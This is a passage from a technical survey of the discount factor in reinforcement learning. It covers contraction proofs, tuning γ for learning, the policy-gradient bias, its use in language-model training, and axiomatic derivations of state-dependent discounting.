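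David Blackwell's "Discounted Dynamic Programming" (1965) extended the theory to much more general sets of states and actions. He showed that an update B on bounded estimates is a contraction if raising the estimates never lowers the result and adding a constant c to every estimate adds at most γc to the result. Under these conditions, if estimates v exceed estimates w by at most D everywhere, then Bv exceeds Bw by at most γD. Blackwell also proved that, with bounded rewards and finitely many actions, some stationary policy is optimal.

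These proofs hold regardless of which states lead to which, whereas Bellman's 1957 theorem required interlinked states. Dewanto and Gallagher count this among the main practical advantages of discounting, since a learning program usually does not know the structure of its environment in advance. This advantage does not make discounting the right objective.

### When γ can equal 1

A single state that gives a reward of 1 at every step has the Bellman update v → 1 + γv. At γ = 0.9, starting from 0, the estimates are 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on, approaching 10. At γ = 1 they are 1, 2, 3 and so on without limit, and the equation v = 1 + v has no solution. Two estimates that start at 0 and 50 also stay 50 apart after every sweep when γ = 1. If the reward is 0 instead, still with γ = 1, the equation becomes v = v, which every number solves.

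Setting γ = 1 is safe if the task always ends after a fixed number of steps, as in a game with a limited number of moves, or if it is certain to end and does so quickly enough. For games without discounting, *Stationary Anonymous Sequential Games with Undiscounted Rewards* requires that, from any state and under any stationary policy, the chance of reaching the end within a given number of steps is at least some p₀ > 0.

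If a task always has at least a 10% chance of ending within the next three steps, whatever the agent does, then its chance of lasting more than 3m steps is at most 0.9^m, and its expected length is at most 30 steps. Every three undiscounted sweeps shrink the largest difference between two lists of values by at least 10%, so the convergence argument works with 0.9 in place of γ.

If the agent can avoid ending a task, whether γ = 1 works depends on the rewards. In a maze with a reward of −1 per step, wandering for ever gives an unlimited loss, so the best policy still heads for the exit and the values are sensible. If each step instead gives 0 and the exit gives 1, leaving after 10 steps is worth no more than leaving after 10,000. The update also has false solutions. An estimate of 5 in every square never changes, because each square has a neighbour with the same estimate, even though the agent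 can collect at most 1.

### From planning to learning

Dynamic programming requires the transition probabilities, while reinforcement learning estimates values from experience. Richard Sutton's "Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences" (1988) adjusted each prediction towards the next one. Its main example was predicting the chance that a random walk over five positions would step off the right side rather than the left. From left to right, the true values are 1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 5/6. This task needs no discounting because every walk ends, but Sutton used a discounted sum for predictions with no natural end.

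Christopher Watkins's thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989), introduced Q-learning, which estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action in each state. After taking action a in state s, receiving a reward r and arriving in s′, the program updates its estimate by

Q(s, a) ← (1−α)Q(s, a) + α[ r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) ],

where α is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. On average, the expression in brackets equals a Bellman update for that state and action, so γ below 1 again pulls the estimates together. The progress is slower because the program moves only part of the way each time. In the state that pays 1 for ever, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, each update removes 1% of the error, so a thousandfold reduction takes 688 updates instead of 66.

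According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026), dynamic programming converges geometrically, while reinforcement learning with enough exploration has weaker guarantees but can handle problems too large to solve exactly.

### The reasons researchers gave

According to *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996), γ can be interpreted as an interest rate, the probability of living another step, or "a mathematical trick to bound the infinite sum". The survey gives a "dominant reason" for the wide attention to the discounted model: it is easier to handle mathematically than the finite-horizon model.

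The survey also illustrates a possible drawback of this convenience with an agent that chooses once among three paths. The paths give rewards of 2, 10 and 11 per step forever, starting after 2, 5 and 6 steps respectively. The table adds γ = 0.95 to the survey's cases.

| Path | First 5 steps | γ = 0.2 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.95 | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per step | 6 | 0.1 | 16.2 | 36.1 | 2 |
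| 10 per step | 0 | 0.004 | 59.0 | 154.8 | 10 |
| 11 per step | 0 | 0.0009 | 58.5 | 161.7 | 11 |

The path that gives a reward of 10 per step is better than the one that gives 11 only if γ is below 10/11, about 0.909. An agent with γ = 0.9 therefore gives up 1 unit per step forever to start collecting one step sooner. (The survey says that the path with reward 10 is also best over 1,000 steps, but it yields 9,950 in total, while the path with reward 11 yields 10,934.) As in the earlier example of the two loops, giving up the extra unit is a mistake if γ is there only to keep the sum finite.

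Later writers still give both mathematical reasons for discounting and interpretations of it. *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (2022) describes γ as a preference for immediate rewards and also calls it "necessary for mathematical reasons", because the total could otherwise diverge. This claim is too strong for tasks that always end. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) gives discounting two purposes, to remove the infinite sum and to set how much the agent cares about the future.

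Some papers add a discount factor for mathematical reasons and interpret it afterward. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) deals with systems that must reach a target without hitting anything. Success depends on the worst moments along the way, so there is no infinite sum to keep finite. The undiscounted update is still not guaranteed to be a contraction, so the paper introduces γ to make it one and interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues.

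Economists use the same Bellman equation but usually treat γ as a fact about the decision maker. A firm's γ can come from the interest rate it faces, and QuantEcon's textbook on dynamic programming covers discount rates that change over time. A person's γ is part of their preferences, which Samuelson hoped to measure from how they spend. Rawat contrasts economists, who try to infer preferences and how the environment works from data, with engineers, who typically take the objective as given and try to compute a good policy. An economist who assumes γ = 0.9 for a household can therefore be wrong, and may find this out from how much the household saves, while an engineer who chooses 0.9 for a program often has no one's preferences to check it against.

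## The discount factor as a tuned setting in reinforcement learning

Engineers can usually check their choice of γ against a score. For example, a program that plays a video game may learn from discounted rewards, while its developers judge it by its total points, with no discount on later ones. Tang, Rowland and colleagues note in *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors* that practitioners often estimate values with one discount factor and define the objective with another. Nota and Thomas (2019) write in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that the discounted objective corresponds to few real-world tasks. If γ is part of the learning method rather than the goal, engineers can use whichever value leads to the best score, and that value is often well below the discount factor in the goal itself.

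### A shorter horizon in Tetris

Petrik and Scherrer (2008), in *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, trained a program to play Tetris. The game has too many board positions to store a value for each, so the program estimated values from a few features of the board and applied the Bellman update to these estimates. A cleared line counts the same whenever it comes, so the goal's γ is 1. The program cleared about 4,000 lines per game when trained with γ = 1, and a little over 20,000 when trained with γ between 0.84 and 0.88, which gives an effective horizon of about seven steps.

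To explain this, they split the loss from planning with a lower factor β, when the goal's factor is γ, into two parts. The discount error comes from ignoring distant rewards. It is at most

r_max [ 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−β) ],

the gap between the two effective horizons times the largest reward. The approximation error comes from the imperfect value estimates, and the standard bound on it grows as fast as 1/(1−β)³. Raising β shrinks the discount error and inflates the bound on the approximation error, so the total can be smallest somewhere in between. In their example the goal's γ is 0.9, rewards go up to 10, and each round of estimates is off by up to 1% of the largest possible value. The bound is lowest at a β of about 0.8. Even there it allows a loss of 69, when no policy can earn more than 100.

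Petrik and Scherrer doubted that this bound explained their result, because in any fixed problem the true approximation error grows no faster than 1/(1−β). The discount error changes at the same rate, so a lower β need not help. They attributed the result to the timing of rewards. A Tetris board is 10 squares wide and each piece covers 4, so a line takes 2.5 pieces on average, whereas the estimates can be wrong at every step. Lowering the discount factor then removes more error than reward. If the goal's γ is 0.99, their formula predicts a gain from β = 0.89 only when the approximation error could reduce the value by at least 40% of its maximum. The argument correctly predicts that a lower discount factor can help, but it does not account for a fivefold gain.

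### Planning with a model learned from little data

Value estimates can also be wrong because the program has too little data. Suppose each step of a ten-step plan succeeds 90% of the time, but succeeded 95% of the time in a small sample. The program overestimates each step's chance of success by only five percentage points, but it estimates the whole plan's chance at about 60% when it is about 35%. A program that compares many long plans will also tend to choose one whose chance of success the sample overstates.

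In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) analysed this as overfitting, like drawing a wiggly curve through a few noisy points. Their program estimates transition probabilities by counting observed transitions, then uses a guidance discount factor γ to compute the best policy for the estimated model. A separate evaluation discount factor, γ_eval, defines the goal.

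For given rewards, the number of policies that could be optimal under some set of transition probabilities depends on γ. At γ = 0 there is only one (barring ties), because the agent takes the largest immediate reward in every state and errors in the transition probabilities cannot change its choice. The number never falls as γ rises, and when γ is close to 1 it includes at least a quarter of all policies if there are two actions. With 10 states and 2 actions, it rises from 1 to at least 256 of the 1,024 policies. A lower γ therefore limits how many different policies the agent could end up with because of errors in the transition probabilities.

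Let n be the number of times the program has tried each action in each state, and N_γ the number of policies that could be optimal at γ. With |S| states and |A| actions, Jiang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1−δ, the loss is at most

r_max [ 1/(1−γ_eval) − 1/(1−γ) ] + (2 r_max/(1−γ)²) √( ln(2|S||A|N_γ/δ) / 2n ).

The first term is Petrik and Scherrer's discount error. The second grows with γ and shrinks with more data. With 10 states, 2 actions, γ_eval = 0.99, r_max = 1, 95% confidence, and N_γ replaced by 1,024 for simplicity, the bound is smallest when the effective horizon is roughly √(n/109). For n = 10,000 samples of every action in every state, the horizon is about 10 steps, or γ ≈ 0.9, and four times as much data doubles it. The bound gives a reason for the best γ to rise with the amount of data, but its guarantee is very weak because it only limits the loss to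 about 95 when the largest possible total is 100.

The experiment showed the effect at far smaller sample sizes. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random MDPs with 10 states and 2 actions, and gave the program between 5 and 50 recorded runs of ten steps each. With γ_eval at 0.99, the best guidance factor averaged well below 0.99 at every sample size, and it rose with more data in almost all the MDPs. They could also choose γ from the data alone, by splitting the records into three parts, computing a policy from two of them and testing it on a model built from the third. This method did nearly as well as the best fixed γ at each sample size.

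Planning with a short horizon sacrificed little reward in these MDPs. Each action led to one of five randomly chosen states, so the effects of a choice faded within a few steps. A short horizon would do much more harm in a maze with a single distant reward, because an agent that doesn't plan far enough ahead to reach the reward has no basis for choosing a direction, however good its model is.

### A lower γ as a penalty on large values

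Many programs learn values directly, without a model of the environment, by the temporal-difference method that Sutton introduced. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, show what a lower γ does there. The program adjusts its estimate V(s) in proportion to r + γV(s′) − V(s). If γ_e is the factor in the goal, we can rewrite this as

(γ/γ_e) [ (γ_e/γ) r + γ_e V(s′) − V(s) − ((γ_e−γ)/γ) V(s) ].

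This is the update for γ_e with a smaller learning rate, slightly larger rewards and an extra term that pulls V(s) towards zero. If γ_e is 0.99 and γ is 0.9, the pull is 10% of the current estimate. A penalty on the square of each estimate would have the same effect. Statisticians call this regularisation and use it to stop a model from fitting noise.

If that is all a lower γ does, other penalties should work too. Amit and colleagues compared lowering γ with a standard penalty on large parameters. On random 4×4 grids the two did about equally well, and both helped most when data were scarce, covered the states evenly and came from a process that moved slowly between regions. On simulated robots, trained on at most 200,000 steps of experience and scored without discounting, each method did better on some tasks. The best γ was around 0.99 with 200,000 steps and generally lower with fewer.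 For a four-legged robot it went as low as 0.8, an effective horizon of five steps.

Later work has mostly refined the account of when a shorter planning horizon helps. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) relates the best horizon to structural features of the MDP, and its results suggest that a short one helps particularly when the agent cannot observe the full state. *POMRL* (2022) studies a series of related tasks with 5 to 50 samples each and again finds that the best γ rises with the number of samples. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) varies the horizon by state. Its program learns how quickly its model's errors build up around each state and plans further ahead where the model is reliable.

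### Why learning becomes less stable near γ = 1

The contraction argument implies that dynamic programming converges more slowly as γ rises. Learning from samples adds other problems. The table is for a program that receives an average reward of 1 at every step.

| γ | True value | Error if every update aims 0.1 too high | Standard deviation of the discounted sum, if each reward has independent noise of 1 |
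|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10 | 7.1 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 100 | 22.4 |

The errors build up because each estimate is used to compute the target for another. If an error of 0.1 is added to every target, the excess e in the estimates satisfies e = 0.1 + γe, so it settles at 0.1/(1−γ). Q-learning is prone to this bias because it takes the maximum over several noisy estimates, which tends to be too high.

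As γ approaches 1, the values also become large compared with the differences that matter for choosing an action. If a program normally earns 1 point per step and a mistake loses 1 point with no later effects, the mistake lowers the value by 10% when γ = 0.9 but by only 0.1% when γ = 0.999. Subtracting the average reward from every reward removes most of the value that the actions have in common.

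Estimates can even grow without limit when a neural network produces them. A network generalises, so raising its estimate for one state also raises its estimates for similar states. Suppose it always rates the next state 0.5% higher than the current one, all rewards are 0, and the program updates only the current state. At γ = 0.99 the target is 0.995 times the current estimate, so the estimate shrinks towards the correct value of 0. At γ = 0.999 the target is about 1.004 times the current estimate, so the estimate grows with every update. Updating the next state as well can prevent this. Nota and Thomas note that, under standard conditions, temporal-difference learning converges for linear estimates and data from the agent's own policy, but that it can diverge for nonlinear estimates.

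One remedy is to begin with a low γ and raise it as the estimates improve. In experiments on Atari games, this let the agent learn in considerably fewer steps. Amit and colleagues trace the idea to 1997 work by Danil Prokhorov and Donald Wunsch.

### The missing weight in actor-critic methods

An actor-critic program has two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates their values. The actor is a policy with adjustable parameters, and learning means moving the parameters in the direction that increases the expected total reward, called the policy gradient. For the discounted sum over an episode the gradient is

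E[ Σ γ^t ψ(s_t, a_t) Q(s_t, a_t) ].

Here ψ is the change in the parameters that makes action a_t more likely in state s_t, and Q is the critic's value for that action, with rewards discounted from step t. The factor γ^t appears because the objective discounts rewards from the start of the episode, so the rewards that follow step t already have low weights.

Most programs leave out the factor γ^t. With γ = 0.99, it would give a decision at step 1,000 about 0.00004 times the weight of the first decision, so the program would learn almost nothing about the later part of a long episode. But without γ^t, the formula is no longer the gradient of the discounted sum. Thomas (2014) pointed this out in *Bias in Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms* for several popular algorithms whose designers had claimed unbiased estimates. He proved that for some MDPs the same updates are unbiased for the average reward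 instead. He also derived corrected algorithms but argued that they were not practical.

Nota and Thomas asked whether the shortened formula is the gradient of any function. They answered this for episodic tasks with an example in which an agent makes up to two decisions. It first continues or quits, and if it continues, it takes either a reward of 1 or nothing. Let x be the probability that it continues and y the probability that it then takes the reward. The expected total reward is xy, so at γ = 1 the gradient is y with respect to x and x with respect to y. The usual update instead uses γy for x, because the reward comes one step after the first decision, and x for y.

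If the update were the gradient of some function, its integral around any closed path would be zero. Around the square path from (x, y) = (0.2, 0.2) to (0.8, 0.2), (0.8, 0.8), (0.2, 0.8) and back to the start, the integral is 0.36(1−γ), which is 0.036 at γ = 0.9. The update therefore does not follow the gradient of the discounted total, the undiscounted total or any other function.

Because the update that omits γ^t is not the gradient of any objective, it can produce a bad policy. In another example from Nota and Thomas, the agent makes two choices with a single shared parameter, so it must choose A with the same probability both times. On the first choice, A gives a reward of 1 and B gives −1. On the second, A gives −2 and leads to a later reward of 100, while B gives 2 and leads to a later loss of 100. Always choosing A earns 99 in total, and always choosing B earns −99. With γ = 0, the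 critic estimates only immediate rewards. The first choice then pushes the agent towards A by a margin of 2 and the second pushes it towards B by a margin of 4, so the agent learns to always choose B. That is the worst policy for the undiscounted total, and also for the discounted total, which at γ = 0 is just the first reward. Restoring γ^t would remove the second push. Nota and Thomas report that similar examples exist for γ of 0.99 and higher when the task is long enough.

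All eight of the popular algorithms Nota and Thomas reviewed omit the factor, and only one of the eight original papers acknowledged the omission. In their revised version of October 2026, they explain that the proof covers updates that sum over whole episodes of the agent's current behaviour. It does not directly cover algorithms that reuse old data or that improve a fixed objective for each batch, as the widely used PPO does. Nota and Thomas say it is still an open question why these methods work well in practice.

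On a more charitable reading, the real goal is the undiscounted total, so γ^t equals 1 and nothing is missing. The critic's γ is then an approximation that makes values easier to learn, much like the lower γ in Tetris. This explains why the omission often helps, but the example with A and B shows that the approximation can be disastrous.

Attempts to correct the update have had mixed results. *Correcting discount-factor mismatch in on-policy policy gradient methods* (2023) notes that restoring γ^t can perform worse than omitting it, and proposes a different correction that keeps the usual way of collecting data. *Analysis of On-policy Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) describes the mismatch as persistent and says that existing corrections add considerable complexity.

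### From Atari to Dota 2

Well-known game-playing systems used a wide range of horizons. The Atari agent that Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2015 used γ = 0.99 and chose an action every fourth frame, or 15 times a second. They scored it on the points it collected in up to five minutes of play. DeepMind's later MuZero used 0.997 on Atari and no discounting in chess, Go and shogi, where every game ends with a win, a loss or a draw. According to OpenAI's 2018 announcement of OpenAI Five, γ rose from 0.998 to 0.9997 during training.

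| System | γ | Half-life | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari agent, 2015 | 0.99 | 4.6 seconds | 6.7 seconds |
| MuZero on Atari | 0.997 | 15 seconds | 22 seconds |
| OpenAI Five in 2018, at the start | 0.998 | 46 seconds | 67 seconds |
| OpenAI Five in 2018, at the end | 0.9997 | 5 minutes | 7.4 minutes |

The Atari agent's horizon was less than a fortieth of the playing time its developers used to evaluate it. OpenAI Five trained with a longer horizon only after it had learned with a shorter one.

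### Language models

When developers use reinforcement learning to train a large language model on problems with checkable answers, each token (a small unit of text) is a step, and the only reward may come at the end, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the undiscounted total is then the model's success rate. Every answer has a length limit and must end, so γ = 1 is safe.

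Published methods for training language models mostly use γ = 1. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a 2022 model, on human ratings without discounting. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model, also has no discount. GRPO samples several answers to the same question and gives every token in an answer the same credit, based on how that answer's reward compares with the others. It has no critic, so it avoids the problem of errors in one value estimate feeding into another, which is one of the main reasons for a lower γ. AI companies publish too little about their current commercial models to establish how common γ = 1 is among them.

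Even a γ very close to 1 has large effects at these lengths. At γ = 0.9999, a correct answer is worth 0.37 after 10,000 tokens and 0.61 after 5,000. Under that objective, a model earns slightly more reward on average by being right 55% of the time in 5,000 tokens than 90% of the time in 10,000. Ayoub and colleagues use this effect to make models reason more briefly without losing accuracy. They discount only the reward for correctness, and only by the number of reasoning tokens, so the model has no incentive to cut its final answer short. Here γ is part of the goal again, because generating tokens takes time and money.

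For an agent that works over many turns, such as one that browses websites, a step can be a whole turn. Group-in-Group Policy Optimization, a 2025 method by Lang Feng and colleagues, uses γ = 0.95 per turn, so an action 20 turns before success gets about 36% of the credit that the final action gets. If a turn takes 200 tokens, this discount is equivalent to about 0.9997 per token. Other methods give every turn equal credit for the final result, as GRPO does with tokens.

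## Whether a constant discount factor can represent rational preferences

If γ is only a setting of the learning method, the goal may weigh the future differently. Koopmans derived a constant γ for someone who ranks fixed streams of consumption, whereas an agent in an MDP chooses actions whose results are uncertain. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) showed that reasonable conditions on such choices lead to a discount factor that can depend on the state and the action, so a constant γ is only a special case.

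### Seven axioms

Pitis's agent ranks prospects, each consisting of a starting state and a policy. A prospect covers everything that might happen from that state on. Ranking single trajectories, the sequences of states and actions that actually occur, would be less clear. For example, if a driver runs a red light and gets home safely, it is uncertain whether the ranking should count the crash that could have happened.

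The first four axioms are von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions on choices between lotteries, and the other three concern time:

- Asymmetry: if the agent prefers p to q, it does not also prefer q to p.
- Negative transitivity: if it does not prefer p to q, and does not prefer q to r, then it does not prefer p to r.
- Independence: if it prefers p to q, it also prefers a lottery between p and r to a lottery between q and r with the same odds.
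- Continuity: if it prefers p to q and q to r, some lottery between p and r is better than q and some other one is worse.
- Irrelevance of unrealizable actions: two policies that produce the same behaviour from a state are equally good there, even if they differ in situations that never arise.
- Dynamic consistency: it prefers "take action a, then follow Π" to "take action a, then follow Ω" exactly when, having taken a but not yet seen the result, it prefers Π to Ω.
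- Horizon continuity: as n grows, the utility of following Π for n steps and Ω afterwards approaches the utility of following Π forever.

Pitis also assumes that the ranking depends only on the current state, and not on the date or on how the agent got there.

By the first four axioms, the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function U. Now fix a state s and an action a. The agent can rank the policies it might follow next before taking a, by U(s, aΠ), or just after, by the expected utility of Π from the next state s′. By dynamic consistency the two rankings agree, even for lotteries over policies. Two utility functions that agree on every lottery can differ only in their zero and their unit. So one is a constant plus a positive multiple of the other:

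U(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) E[U(s′, Π)].

The constant R acts as a reward and the multiple Γ as a discount factor. The argument treats each state and action separately, so Γ can differ between state-action pairs. Only horizon continuity restricts Γ, by requiring that the far future eventually stop mattering. Every MDP with bounded rewards and a constant γ below 1 satisfies all seven axioms, so constant discounting is rational by this standard, but the axioms don't require it.

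### The cliff

In Pitis's main example, an agent walks along a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths. It can step down one level at a time but cannot climb back up. Walking forever has utility 100 on the low path, 0 on the middle path and 50 on the high path.

From the high path, the agent can also go straight down to the low path, which has utility 70, or stay for one step and then go down, which has utility 60. Since 60 is halfway between 50 and 70, the agent is indifferent between waiting one step and tossing a coin to decide whether to go down now or never. Putting both plans into the recursion gives

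50 = R + 50Γ and 60 = R + 70Γ,

so Γ must be 0.5 for staying on the high path. From the middle path, staying forever has utility 0, going down at once 80, and going down after one step 70. The same calculation gives Γ = 70/80 = 0.875. No constant γ can equal both numbers, although the preferences satisfy all seven axioms.

A real agent chooses only between prospects that start from its current state, so to compare prospects from different states, Pitis imagines a designer who decides which state to put the agent in. This device is easy to doubt, but the conflict between 0.5 and 0.875 does not depend on it, because each discount factor comes from three plans that start on the same path.

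### A correct optimum with a wrong order below it

A constant γ can still give the right best policy. Let U*(s, a) be the utility of taking a and then acting optimally. Pitis proves that for any γ below 1, the rewards

R(s, a) = U*(s, a) − γ E[U*(s′)]

produce an MDP with the same optimal policy and the same optimal values. On the cliff with γ = 0.9, the reward for staying on the high path is 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3. The model also gives the right value to any single mistake followed by optimal behaviour, but not to mistakes that continue.

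| Plan | True utility | Model with γ = 0.5 | Model with γ = 0.875 | Model with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low path forever | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Middle path, down at once | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| High path, down at once | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| High path, down after one step | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| High path forever | 50 | 50 | −10 | −30 |
| Middle path forever | 0 | 60 | 0 | −20 |

For every γ below 1, the model gives a value exactly 10 higher to following the middle path forever than to following the high path forever, although the true utility of the middle path is 50 lower.

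This can mislead an agent that has not found the optimal policy. Suppose an agent on the high path has learned how to step down to the middle path but not how to leave the middle path. Staying on the high path has a true utility of 50. With the rewards and factors that Pitis gives for the cliff, stepping down and then walking on forever has a true utility of −2. The model with γ = 0.9 assigns −30 to staying and −20 to stepping down, so the agent steps down.

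Pitis also derives the size of the error. For an agent that stays on one path forever, with true factor Γ, the true utility is

U = V − (V* − V)(Γ − γ)/(1 − Γ),

where V is the model's value for that plan and V* its optimal value from the same path. On the high path this is −30 − 100 × (−0.4)/0.5 = 50. The error shrinks to zero as V approaches V*, so a policy that is nearly optimal in the model is nearly optimal in truth. Between two policies that are both far from optimal, the model's order can be wrong. Pitis suggests that the preferences of a general-purpose agent may be so complex that every intelligent agent falls short of the optimum, in which case the ranking of imperfect policies is the one that counts.

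The theorem also has a consequence for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour. Any optimal behaviour that satisfies the axioms can be explained by some reward function with a constant γ. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the fitted rewards rank mistakes correctly.

### Can the factor exceed 1?

Two earlier derivations reached almost the same recursion but kept the factor from exceeding 1. One is Richard Meyer's, from 1976. The other is by Epstein (1983), in *Stationary Cardinal Utility and Optimal Growth under Uncertainty*, whose agent ranks lotteries over endless consumption streams, with consumption in each period between zero and a fixed maximum. Epstein obtains

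U(c, y) = v(c) + B(c) U(y),

where c is consumption now, y is the rest of the stream and B(c) is a discount factor that depends on c.

Epstein's assumptions make U bounded, which rules out any B(c) above 1. If B(c) were 1.1 and two streams differed in utility by 1, putting 100 periods of c in front of both would raise the difference to about 13,800, and more periods would raise it without limit. Continuity rules out B(c) = 1. In that case v(c) would have to be 0, so putting any number of periods of c in front of a stream would leave its utility unchanged. But as the number of periods grows, the stream approaches c forever, so every stream would be as good as c forever. Epstein therefore proves impatience for all programmes, whereas Koopmans had proved it only for certain classes, and Epstein attributes the difference to the presence of risk.

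Pitis has two replies. The first is that in the 2019 framework a trajectory has no utility apart from the discounted sum of its rewards, which need not converge. The second is that an agent has no reason to rank sequences that cannot happen, such as a chess game in which White plays the same opening move forever.

A slippery version of the cliff shows how a factor above 1 can be harmless. Each time the agent tries to stay on the high path, it slides down to the middle path half the time. Let Γ be 1.2 for staying, with a reward of 25, and suppose that after a slide the agent goes straight down to the low path, which is worth 80. The utility X of always trying to stay satisfies

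X = 25 + 1.2(0.5X + 0.5 × 80),

so X = 182.5. The sum of rewards along a walk that never slips is infinite, but such a walk has probability zero. On average each attempt to stay multiplies the weight of continuing on the high path by 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the agent never slipped, the same factor of 1.2 would violate horizon continuity.

Epstein's conclusion still holds in his own setting, where the agent must rank streams that include consuming c forever. In an MDP, the transition probabilities determine which sequences can occur, so whether rationality requires the factor to be at most 1 depends on whether a rational agent must have preferences about impossible sequences.

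Economists have since relaxed the limit too. According to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), Stachurski and Zhang let the discount factor vary with the state and require only that it be below 1 on average in the long run. They apply the method to asset prices and interest rates.

Discount factors above 1 can leave an agent that chooses at random without a finite value. Many learning programs take each action with a probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's value and β controls how strongly they favour the best action. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) gives an example with one state and two actions. The safe action has a reward of 10 and a discount factor of 0.5, and the risky one has a reward of −25 and a factor of 2. Always taking the safe action is best and is worth 20. But an agent that randomises sometimes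 takes the risky action. The equation for its value includes a bonus for randomising and has no finite solution when β is below about 0.382.

This example violates horizon continuity because taking the risky action once, twice, three times or four times before playing safe forever has value 15, 5, −15 or −55, and the value keeps falling with each further repetition. Pitis proves that the equation has exactly one solution for every β if the far future eventually stops mattering under every stationary policy.

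### What makes the factor constant

In Epstein's paper, the discount factor is also constant if preferences between lotteries over the first two periods do not depend on later consumption. This condition is the lottery counterpart of Koopmans' condition 3′a. Epstein shows that requiring it only for lotteries over the first period is not enough, because the factor can then still vary with v(c).

The condition is restrictive when an action changes how much everything after it matters. An agent whose actions carry different risks of breakdown, like the owner of the gold-mining machine, has good reasons to violate it.

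Later work in reinforcement learning starts from the reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton's claim that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) add memorylessness to the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the condition that an agent can ignore its past when it compares possible futures. Preferences that satisfy these axioms can be represented by a reward and a positive multiplier for each transition, much like Pitis's R and Γ. Only a stronger axiom, additivity, makes every multiplier equal to 1, so that the representation is a plain sum of rewards.

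Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, use a single axiom, temporal γ-indifference, that covers both cases. Let t be one transition, meaning an observation and an action, and let A and B be two histories that might follow it. The agent must be indifferent between these lotteries:

- "t, then A" with probability 1/(1+γ(t)), and otherwise B alone;
- "t, then B" with probability 1/(1+γ(t)), and otherwise A alone.

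When γ(t) is 1, the lotteries are even, and the agent does not mind which history t delays. When γ(t) is 0.5, the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. Writing the indifference in expected utilities gives

u(t, A) − u(t, B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)].

Putting t in front of two histories therefore multiplies the difference between their utilities by γ(t). If B is the empty history, with utility 0, this gives the familiar recursion u(t, A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A).

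The axiom allows any function γ(t) between 0 and 1, so γ is constant only if one number works for every transition. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) separately states the version with a single number, calling it "Fixed Discount Indifference". That version is a weak justification for a constant γ because it nearly assumes its conclusion. Epstein's condition is more informative because one can judge it without thinking about discounting.

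| Conditions added to expected utility | Resulting factor |
|---|---|
| Pitis: dynamic consistency and horizon continuity | positive, varies with state and action, can exceed 1 |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh: memorylessness | positive, varies with the transition, can exceed 1 |
| Epstein: stationarity and a future that is independent of past consumption | between 0 and 1, varies with consumption |
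| Epstein: also lotteries over two periods independent of later ones | constant, between 0 and 1 |
| Bowling and colleagues: temporal γ-indifference | from 0 to 1, varies with the transition |
| The same axiom with one number for every transition | constant |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh: additivity | always 1 |

### Episodes and hyperbolic agents

Varying discount factors were useful in reinforcement learning before these derivations. Martha White's *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) attaches a factor between 0 and 1 to each transition. A delivery robot might use 0.99 on every step except the one on which it hands over a parcel, where the factor is 0. The robot carries on working, but its next delivery has no effect on the value of the current one. White's formalism can therefore describe episodic and continuing tasks in the same way. As Bowling and colleagues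 point out, an ordinary episodic task with γ = 0.99 does not, strictly speaking, have a constant factor in this formalism, because the factor is 0 when the episode ends.

Hyperbolic weights are a harder case. William Fedus and colleagues, in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, start from the identity

∫₀¹ γ^(kt) dγ = 1/(1+kt).

A hyperbolic weight is an average of exponential ones, as in Sozou's account of an unknown hazard rate. Fedus et al. (2019) built a program that learns values for several discount factors at once and averages them. They found that learning at several horizons often improved a strong Atari-playing agent, whether or not it used hyperbolic weights.

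*Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) objects that they overlooked the need for policies that change with time, a point it credits to Schultheis and colleagues. With hyperbolic weights, the best action in a state can depend on the date. Weights measured from the agent's current time break dynamic consistency, as Strotz showed, so they don't fit Pitis's recursion. Weights measured from a fixed starting date fit it if the state includes the time. With k = 1, the factor is 1/2 at the first step, then 2/3, then 3/4, and so on towards 1. Horizon continuity still fails if the agent can earn a reward of 1 at every step forever, because these weights sum to infinity.

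### Adding information to the state

Pitis shows that no constant γ works on the three states of the cliff example, but a richer description of the state, such as one that includes the time, might make one work.

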